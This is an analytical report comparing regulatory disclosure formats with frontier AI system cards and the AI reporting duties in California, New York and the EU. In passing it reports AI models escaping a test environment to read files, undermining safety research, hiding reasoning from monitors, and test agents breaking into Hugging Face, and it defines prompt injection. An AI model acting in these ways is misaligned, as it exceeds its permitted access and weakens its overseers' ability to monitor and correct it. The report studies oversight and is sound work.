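ECHA did 301 compliance checks in 2023 and 214 in 2025, according to JD Supra and ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* (2026). By then it had checked just over 30% of the substances that companies had registered before 2019 in amounts of at least 100 tonnes a year. According to EU Transition Pathways, an ECHA review found that dossiers had improved in quality but that many substances still awaited full evaluation.

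The standard format let the German reviewers apply the same seven tests to 1,814 dossiers, because each kind of information had its own place. With free-form reports, they would have had to spend much of their time looking for it. But companies can sell a chemical once they have registered it, so they had good reason to pass the completeness check and less reason to do more.

### Security plans for cloud services

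Bank accounts and most chemical tests produce numbers, but much of what a technology company tells a regulator about safety is a written description of its precautions, which is harder to put into standard fields. The American government has tried to put such descriptions into standard fields for cloud services, which are software and storage that customers use over the internet on a provider's computers.

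US federal agencies generally require cloud services to be approved by the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Under the program's older route, a provider writes a long security plan explaining how it meets each required safeguard, or control. An outside assessor tests the controls, and the provider lists the faults it still has to fix. The plan resembles an AI developer's safety framework, because both describe what a company promises to do about a danger and how it will know whether its precautions work.

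The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, developed a format for these documents called OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language). According to the consultancy Precision Federal (2026), it covers security plans, assessment plans, assessment results and lists of repairs. For example, a control might require the provider to close an employee's account within a day of the employee leaving. The plan describes how the provider does this, the assessor records the test result under the same control number, and any failure goes on the repair list under that number too. Software can then find every control that the provider described but nobody tested, and every failure missing from the repair list.

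A standard format can't ensure that the descriptions entered in it are specific. A provider may still write that it closes accounts "promptly in line with policy", which is as vague in a labelled field as on paper.

In 2025, FedRAMP began a different approach called 20x. It uses short statements of the security a provider should achieve, called Key Security Indicators, and FedRAMP wants software to check them wherever possible. For example, a provider might run a daily program that compares its active accounts with its list of current staff and records any mismatches, instead of describing how it closes accounts. When it opened the first pilot, FedRAMP explained that providers on this route don't need a federal agency to sponsor them.

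The first 20x pilot set few rules about how providers should present their evidence. According to FedRAMP, it received 26 submissions and had produced 12 approvals when it ended in September 2025. FedRAMP also announced that it had cleared its backlog and completed a record 144 approvals that fiscal year. The pilot accounted for at most a twelfth of those, so 20x wasn't the main reason the backlog disappeared.

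The freedom led to uneven submissions, which FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes as ranging from extremely good to "terribly confusing". This variation was tolerable with 26 submissions but would be a serious problem with hundreds.

The second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, tested the approach on services that need stronger security. FedRAMP (2026) reports that it received 14 qualifying submissions. It approved a first group of at most three providers on 6 March and six more by 27 April. Reviews went significantly faster when submissions had a consistent structure, and when providers briefly explained the purpose of each piece of evidence and defined what would count as failing a check. It also helped if the assessor had examined the code that ran the checks.

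These lessons are plausible but come without figures for how long the reviews took. The participants were also a selected group, because FedRAMP accepted only providers that had passed the first pilot, AI services it had prioritised, and tools that met a critical need.

The pilot also showed that someone still has to check the automated checks. A program may report that every account belongs to a current employee because it skips contractors' accounts, and someone has to read the code to find that out. Assessors complained that they didn't know how deeply or widely to test, and FedRAMP concluded that they need more guidance. Automation moved the difficult judgement from the provider's description to the design of its checks, which fewer people may be able to follow.

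FedRAMP then made 20x permanent. According to Knox Systems (2026), a company that helps providers get approval, FedRAMP finished the rules on 24 June 2026 and planned to accept the first submissions on 3 August, followed on 31 August by submissions for services that need stronger security. An official told MeriTalk that providers that stay on the older route will have to make their documents fully machine-readable by about the middle of the 2027 fiscal year. The results so far come from small pilots in which FedRAMP staff worked closely with providers, so the first year of ordinary submissions will be a much better test.

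### When to fix the format

FedRAMP let providers experiment before it wrote permanent rules, and bank regulators had asked their questions for decades before they introduced XBRL. An agency that knows less about its subject may still want a format early, because free text accumulates and companies get used to writing whatever they like. None of these programmes clearly shows what happens when an agency fixes a format too soon, but they suggest where the problems would come from.

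The agency may ask about the wrong things. Companies will collect the data that the form requires and may stop mentioning anything else, as the boiler company could have done with heat. When the agency corrects the form, companies have to change their software again, and the new figures won't be comparable with the old ones. A company that has spent heavily on the first version will have a reason to oppose the correction.

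The time a standard format saves depends on how many reports a regulator receives. If a format saves a reviewer half an hour per report, bank regulators that receive 8,200 reports every quarter save 16,400 hours a year, the work of about nine or ten people. An agency that receives 30 reports a year saves 15 hours, less than the first few meetings about the format would take. A small agency therefore needs another reason to adopt one, usually that it wants to compare companies. To be comparable, companies must measure the same thing in the same way, and getting them to do so is also the main difficulty with templates for reporting AI evaluations.

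An agency can standardise in stages, starting with names, dates and product numbers. Software needs these to link one report to another, and they rarely require new definitions. In August 2024, nine American financial agencies proposed common identifiers for companies, financial products, places and dates, and left each agency to decide later which of its own data collections would use them. By June 2026 the SEC had voted to adopt the final version.

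An agency could start with identifiers like these and leave the rest of the report as text. It could also let companies add their own fields, as the SEC does with custom tags. If many companies add a field for the same thing, that is good evidence that the standard form should include it.

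## What frontier AI developers publish

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly decide for themselves how to write about the dangers of those models. Anthropic and OpenAI published at least 15 safety reports on new or updated models between December 2025 and November 2026, the longest of them 319 pages. A specialist could read them all but would struggle to compare them, because each company has its own danger levels and tests and often changes them between reports.

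### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve developers had one by August 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. According to Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*, OpenAI began publishing system cards with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the danger from all its models together. Its system cards describe how a new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report (Anthropic, 2026).

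Readers often need several documents to understand one. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safeguards as largely the same as those in two earlier cards. *Canonical Provider Documentation* (2026), a July list by the software vendor Ask Sage, shows that some OpenAI models had their own card, others shared one with a larger model, and GPT-4.1 had only a launch announcement.

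Developers also revise their frameworks. METR's list from August 2025 includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and according to *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. If Anthropic used every number in between, it revised the framework four times in nine months. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, while OpenAI was still using version 2, from April 2025. Anthropic also wrote a second framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union.

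### More than a thousand pages

Anthropic published system cards for at least eight releases between February and September 2026, and the table shows the lengths of five of them. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 come from *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) and allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026).

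| Anthropic model | Date of card (2026) | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 212 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | More than 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 232 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 319 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 210 |

These five cards total more than 1,170 pages. The other three covered Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. If those three matched the average length of the five, all eight totaled almost 1,900 pages. Anthropic publishes a card with each major release, and it later released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the autumn.

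OpenAI published at least seven cards or updates in the twelve months to November 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, had grown to about 248,000 characters (roughly 40,000 words) by 20 October.

The documents used to be much shorter. Workroom Productions counted six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5. According to Willison's *System Card*, the card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, had 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

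At two minutes a page, Anthropic's five cards take about 39 hours to read, or one working week. Understanding them takes longer, but they are still very little material compared with the millions of reports the FDA receives. However, cards don't arrive evenly through the year. Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released eight models in ten days of November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

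A regulator concerned with one danger can also skip most of a card. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 divides its 210 pages like this:

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Summary, contents and introduction | 13 |
| Catastrophic risks, including biological weapons | 31 |
| Hacking | 14 |
| Harmful requests, mental health and bias | 18 |
| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | 13 |
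| Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) | 49 |
| The model's own possible welfare | 27 |
| General abilities, such as coding and mathematics | 40 |
| Appendix | 5 |

Chemical and biological weapons take up 16 of these pages. They also took up 16 pages of the Claude 4 card, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), so the 90 pages Anthropic added in between covered other topics. The 40 pages on general abilities are probably of more interest to customers than to a safety regulator.

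Developers also keep editing cards after publishing them. Anthropic changed the Claude Opus 4.6 card on at least three dates in February 2026. It corrected footnotes and a test score. It also added the word "frontier" to a commitment about future models, matching its wording in an earlier card and narrowing which models the commitment covers. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test in September because it had set up the test wrongly, and added appendices on other products. A regulator that saved the first version of either card would need to check the change log before relying on that version.

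Some developers published far less. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, listed more than ten tests for biological and chemical dangers in the Claude 4 card and none for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A short report is easier to read, but it may be short because the company ran few tests.

### Danger levels that don't match

Anthropic and OpenAI each define two danger levels for chemical and biological weapons. The definitions below are from Anthropic's June 2026 card and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework.

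| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | High: gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat |
| Upper level | CB-2: can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a known or new biological one without human help |

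The lower levels are similar, but Anthropic's definition includes using the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating it. If a model helped a student grow a pathogen but not spread it, OpenAI could rate the model High and Anthropic could rate it below CB-1.

The difference between the upper levels matters more. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 because the model couldn't replace most kinds of world-class expert. But Anthropic also thought it could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". OpenAI defines its upper level by what an expert could do with the model, not by whether the model could replace the expert, so the same findings might have put Mythos 5 at that level.

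The tests for a risk level may also cover less than its name suggests. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not chemical ones. By September 2026 Anthropic's human-run tests covered both, but its automated tests still covered only biological risks. Anthropic had also changed its scale since testing Sonnet 4.5, which it had measured against levels called ASL-3 and ASL-4.

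Developers' disclosures about hacking are even harder to compare. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days earlier, Anthropic had described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in their card's summary as its strongest models for hacking so far, but it didn't assign them a level. A regulator can't tell from these disclosures which company's model poses the greater hacking risk.

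Even a single company's terms can be hard to follow. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions from "very low" to "low". In the June card, it had called this risk "very low" in the body but "low" in the summary. Someone who read only the two summaries would have seen "low" both times and missed the change.

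### One model, several scores

The same model can also get very different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model works out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context window.

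The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other companies' models, because that score comes from running them all on the same software. A safety regulator may care more about the higher score, because people who misuse a model will choose the tools that make it work best. Without a note about the software, a reader could easily think the two scores belong to different models.

Small changes to the questions can also hide progress. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI gave its o3 model an early version in which each question had one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in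 *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. Anyone relying on OpenAI's system card would have concluded that o3 knew no more about virology than o1.

Scores from the same developer may not be comparable over time either. One example is resistance to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or file so that an AI model obeys them instead of its user. Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards on his blog, writes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 99.8% of these attacks and GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3%. OpenAI's figure for Astra is 99.79%, but OpenAI had introduced new tests with GPT-5.6, so the figure doesn't show that Astra is about as secure as GPT-5.4. Mowshowitz also thought 99.8% was far too high for a realistic test.

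OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers generally shouldn't compare its scores with those in earlier cards, and it includes new results for some older models that readers can use instead. These results help readers judge whether OpenAI's models are improving, but not how Astra compares with a model from Anthropic or Google.

### What outside graders found

The broadest attempt to compare developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) covered ten developers, whose average score was 37. The average rose to 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

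The fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. The researchers had said from the start that they would change what they measured as the industry developed. The 2024 average was also probably higher because they contacted 19 developers but scored only the 14 that sent in reports. The 2025 researchers do think that transparency got worse, but the 18-point drop is a poor measure of how much.

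According to the index, companies in 2025 tended to publish the results of their capability and risk tests but disclosed less about how they ran them, whether outsiders took part and whether anyone could reproduce the results. They also disclosed little about whether the model had seen the test questions in training. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. If so, publishing a ranking will bring companies up to the average and not much further.

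Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June 2026 system card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the best results, because those results depended on Anthropic's private tests, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The OpenAI and Google cards had similar limits. Anthropic gave more information than the other two companies about how its models compared with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into training, but it gave less about leaks than it used to.

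Simula also found bad results in documents with reassuring summaries. In tests, the UK's AI safety institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in the card, but the summary described the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Simula's article doesn't give the underlying rates, so the rate for Mythos 5 may still be low. The researchers found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

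This problem is worse in a long card than in a short one, because more readers will stop at the summary. A summary that listed every test on which the new model did worse than the last one would help those readers more than an overall impression would.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a more detailed proposal for making test results easier to judge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*) developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. The first version covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and some criteria apply only to certain tests.

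| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Which danger the test concerns, what score would be worrying or reassuring, and a sample question |
| Test design | The number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how reliable the marking was |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | The exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and what testers did to help it succeed |
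| Results | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of attempts, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts scored and how testers recruited them, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results, and any notable disagreements |

A report partially meets a criterion if it contains a minimum set of details, and fully meets it if it also contains all or most of a longer set. Developers can leave out details that would help someone build a weapon if they show them to an independent body that publicly confirms it has seen them. McCaslin and colleagues also provide a three-page template.

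Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of them scored each test separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered their objections.

| Report | Criteria at least partially met for one test |
|---|---|
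| OpenAI o3, laboratory procedures test | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3, long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported test | 5 of 19 |

The Future of Life Institute had rated the same Claude 4 card highly for detail on biological risks because it contained many tests with numerical results and comparisons. STREAM assesses whether a reader can interpret each result, and even the card's best-reported test met fewer than half of the criteria. Adding tests therefore makes a card longer but not necessarily more informative.

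Much of the missing information would be easy to add. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partially met, so companies could improve by copying each other. For example, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how dangerous it was. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others. However, the experts took a harder version of one of the six tests, so the comparison overstates how well the model did against them.

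None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but published no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack. None of the companies fully described how it had tried to get the best performance out of its model, so a low score might mean either that the model was safe or that the testers hadn't tried very hard.

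All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't ignoring it. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was getting more detailed, and the 2026 cards may score better. No developer seems to have announced that it follows STREAM.

STREAM also grades only how well developers report their tests. A developer could describe a badly designed test perfectly and get full marks, much as European chemical companies filed complete dossiers without adequate safety data. STREAM leaves out trials that measure how much a model helps real people and attempts by experts to provoke dangerous answers, both of which may be better evidence of danger than question-and-answer tests.

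Other templates cover some of what STREAM omits. McCaslin and colleagues mention a proposed "Audit Card", on which testers would record their resources, their access and whether anyone independent had reviewed their work. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations for judging safeguards. Judging them well matters more once a developer accepts that its model is dangerous, because the safety of the release then depends on them.

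### Why developers don't want a fixed form

Developers have good reasons to keep changing what they publish. Anthropic argues that the risks of AI models change as the models improve and people use them in new ways, so its methods must change too. The Astra card includes tests of whether the model can hide its reasoning from the software that monitors it. A disclosure form written in 2023 would probably have had no field for these tests.

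Tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI dropped two of its prompt injection tests because recent models had become too good at them. Anthropic had a similar problem with a test of whether a model can run a campaign to manipulate people. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough to suggest a dangerous level of ability, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test had become too easy and partly because its targets were simulated people. If a regulator's form had required that test, companies would still have to report a score that no longer meant much.

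Some of the length comes from developers disclosing problems with their own models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had used a security flaw to read files outside its test environment, an incident the company rated as low severity. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A strict page limit would make it easier for developers to leave out findings like these.

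In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz writes that a lot of material has to be in a card "in case something goes wrong" but looks exactly as expected, and that he tries to skip it. Developers may include this material out of caution, like the companies in Wagner's study of the EPA.

To follow STREAM, a developer has to report how many questions a test had and how experts scored on it, whatever the test. Developers could do this and still replace their tests as often as they like, so the need for new tests doesn't explain why a developer would leave this information out.

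Developers can also make new tests comparable with old ones by running both on the same model. After OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it kept the original results in Astra's card and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Readers can then see how much of a change in score comes from the test and how much from the model.

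## What AI regulators receive and can handle

Developers publish system cards on their own websites, where officials may or may not read them. California, New York and the European Union now also require developers to send some information directly to a government office. California chose its emergency services agency to receive it, New York is setting up an office inside its financial regulator, and the EU has a specialist AI Office.

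### What developers have to send

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a revised version that is much closer to California's law.

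The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, but companies that don't sign it still have to comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
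| What developers send | Incident notices, and summaries of risks from using their models internally | Incident notices, and a statement of who runs and owns the company | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident notices |
| Deadline for incident notices | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
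| Deadline for other documents | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Frameworks within five business days of approval inside the company, model reports by release |
| What stays confidential | Incident notices and risk summaries | Redacted parts of published documents | Full frameworks and model reports |
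| Must the recipient read or reply? | Must review developers' incident notices, but not risk summaries. No duty to reply | Must assess large developers | No deadline for reading or answering a model report |
| Must the recipient publish? | Yearly anonymised report on incidents, from January 2027 | Yearly report, from 2028 | List of the models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk |

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's 72-hour deadline. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the law's 24-hour deadline and the 2028 start for its reports.

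California only requires companies to publish their system cards and safety frameworks, so Cal OES doesn't receive them. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York requires the same frameworks and reports on new models, so a company can write one set for both states. Signatories of the code have to send the AI Office their frameworks and model reports without most of the redactions they can make in the public versions.

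California's lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The law makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardize it. A company must summarize its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or how to present the scores, and it only encourages companies to follow good industry practice. A regulator comparing two companies therefore still has to deal with danger levels that don't match and tests that change.

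Incident notices are more uniform. California's form must have fields for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the model's name, though either office could presumably add a field for it. Without the name, staff would struggle to tell when several notices concern the same model.

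New York will find it easier than California to correct a bad form. Its office can make whatever rules it needs to carry out the law, as IRMI notes. The only regulations that SB 53 specifically lets Cal OES adopt would let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of California's. The federal rule wouldn't have to require companies to send reports to California, so Cal OES could receive fewer notices than it does now.

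The risk summaries are the disclosures most likely to go unread. They concern models that a company uses internally, perhaps long before the public knows about them, so Cal OES is probably the only outsider with the information. But SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to review the summaries, and it exempts them from public records requests. The EPA was in a similar position with chemical risk notices, except that outsiders could eventually read those.

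### Who is there to read it

Cal OES employs about 1,900 people, mostly to deal with fires, earthquakes and other disasters. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the agency's work under SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). In March 2026 the committee's staff recommended postponing a decision on the request.

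The two posts are meant for setting up the systems to receive notices and summaries. The proposal doesn't mention biologists, computer security specialists or anyone else who could judge their contents. But Cal OES runs the state's cybersecurity centre, so it may have people to ask about hacking.

Nobody seems to have estimated what it would cost Cal OES to set up the reporting system and review incident notices before the legislature passed the bill. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) estimated that the state's Department of Justice would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, assuming that the department would do both tasks and enforce the law. Amendments then gave the two tasks to Cal OES. The administration later explained that the amendments came too late for the agency's costs to be included.

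The Department of Justice's request stayed at eight posts. The department still has a lot of work, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties from developers under SB 53 and it also receives reports from whistleblowers. But California now plans to have four times as many people enforcing the law as receiving the information, and the two groups work in different agencies. Cal OES can pass incident notices to other state agencies, but the department's lawyers may never see them unless Cal OES does so routinely.

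California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions still cover the right companies. An April agenda from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026) shows that the department requested one permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants. That manager would also assess the risks of frontier models to the state, follow international standards, and consult researchers, companies and campaigners.

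| Body | Staff for this work | Budget for this work | Incident notices received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 2 proposed | $618,000 a year proposed | No published figure |
| California Department of Justice | 8 proposed | $2.2 million proposed for the first year | Cal OES receives them |
| New York's new office | No published figure | No published figure | None before 2027 |
| AI Office's safety and compliance units | 71 | No published figure | No published figure |

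New York plans to recover at least some of its costs from large developers, who will share the cost of administering the disclosure statements, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This may protect the office from the kind of budget cuts that worsened the problems at the SEC and the EPA. But the statements contain little beyond the company's name, contacts and owners. Assessing the companies, which Government Technology reports the office must also do, will be more expensive.

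The AI Office is much better staffed. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Forkast, a trade news site, later put the total at roughly 165. But the Commission lists six units in the office, including ones for robotics and health, so the total is a poor guide to how many people supervise developers.

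Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts to become available in 2027. If it fills them all, the two units will have about 111 people, 49 fewer than the minimum of 160 that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The gap may be larger, because the compliance unit also works on other parts of the AI Act.

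The AI Office has had trouble filling senior jobs. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that when the office had just over 125 staff, it still lacked a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The office had nevertheless attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. Cohen and Levinthal would probably consider these hires more important than the headcount, because colleagues with related knowledge can check each other's interpretation of a result.

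### How long the reading takes

Nobody has published an estimate of how much work these disclosures create, but page counts give a rough idea. Anthropic's eight system cards from February to September 2026 total an estimated 1,900 pages. OpenAI's seven cards and updates would add about 700 pages if each were as long as the one for GPT-6 Astra (about 100 pages at 400 words a page). The actual number is probably lower because some were short updates.

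If all other developers together published as much as these two, the total would be about 5,200 pages a year in 30 documents. At two minutes a page, one person could read everything in 173 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

Checking takes much longer. The reader has to compare each score with the last card, look for missing details and decide whether the test supports the company's conclusion. About half of Anthropic's September card concerned subjects that a safety regulator would want to check, such as weapons, hacking and whether the model behaves as intended. Suppose that the same is true of every report and that an expert needs between 30 minutes and three hours for each of those pages. Then

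hours = 5,200 × 2 minutes + 2,600 × (30 minutes to 3 hours) ≈ 1,470 to 7,970

At 1,800 working hours a year, this would take 0.8 to 4.4 full-time staff. Most of that range comes from the checking time, which is a guess. Repeating the companies' tests would take more people and a lot of computing power.

| Disclosure | Documents a year | Time for each | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device reports to the FDA | 2 million or more | 10 minutes | At least 185 |
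| Chemical risk notices to the EPA | About 550 | 7.1 hours | About 2 |
| Frontier AI safety reports | About 30 | 49 to 266 hours | About 1 to 4 |

The FDA has to find the few reports that matter among millions, whereas an AI regulator can open every document but may need a sentence on page 180 of one of them. The FDA can also recover more easily if an analyst misreads a report about a faulty pump, because later reports may reveal the same fault. An AI regulator may have only one report on a new model, written by the company that wants to sell it. There is also no equivalent of the proportional reporting ratio for 30 long documents that measure different things.

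Regulators also need more people than the hours of reading alone would require. Four people could supply the hours, but they would have to understand virology, chemical weapons, hacking and how a model might deceive its developers. Few people know two of these subjects well, so an agency that wants a second opinion on each needs about eight specialists, even if none has enough reading to fill the year. By this measure, the AI Office probably has enough people and Cal OES clearly doesn't, unless it can borrow specialists.

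Annual averages also understate the workload in busy periods. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published long system cards two days apart. If eight models came out within ten days, each with a 150-page report, half of which needed checking, the work would take 340 to 1,840 hours. A regulator would need 4 to 23 people to finish in two weeks, and 23 people is more than half of the AI Office's safety unit. The regulator has no deadline and could take longer, but customers would be using the models while it read.

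Even in a busy month, the AI Office receives far less than the FDA. Its bigger difficulty is probably getting specialists to read the right document soon enough for their view to matter.

### The Commission's questions to developers

A regulator can demand more than companies choose to disclose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from their developers.

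Forkast reports that the AI Office used this power on 29 August, sending formal requests to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. The office had issued no fines by early September. Forkast's account needs some caution, because 29 August was a Saturday, an unusual day for the Commission to send formal requests. Forkast also describes the requests as preparation for a wave of enforcement in the last quarter of the year, but this is its own interpretation of the office's plans.

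Requests of this kind can solve several problems with system cards. The AI Office can ask every company the same question, require companies to report the number of attempts behind a score, and demand details they left out of their public reports. It can also control how much it receives by asking only for what its staff have time to read, which avoids the problem Wagner complained about in American rulemaking, where senders decide how much the agency receives.

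A broad request can just as easily overload the office. If 30 companies each sent 100 pages for each of the two groups of questions, the office would have 6,000 pages to read, more than a year's worth of safety reports by the estimate above. Companies also have the usual reason to send too much, because the Commission can fine them for an incomplete answer but has no obvious penalty for a long one.

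### Too many notices or too few

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack to the public. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published independent ones. |

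The victim told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI found out that it was probably responsible. A duty to report incidents couldn't have made OpenAI give notice earlier, because the deadline starts when a company discovers the incident.

If all three sets of rules had applied and OpenAI had discovered the incident on 20 July, it would have had to notify New York by 23 July, the AI Office by 25 July (its limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days) and California by 4 August. All three deadlines come before the reports of 26 August, so officials would have learned from a first notice that a breach had happened but probably little about why. The EU's code deals with this by requiring updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. California allows a company to amend its notice but doesn't require it to.

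It's not clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the breach at all. The law defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
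- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
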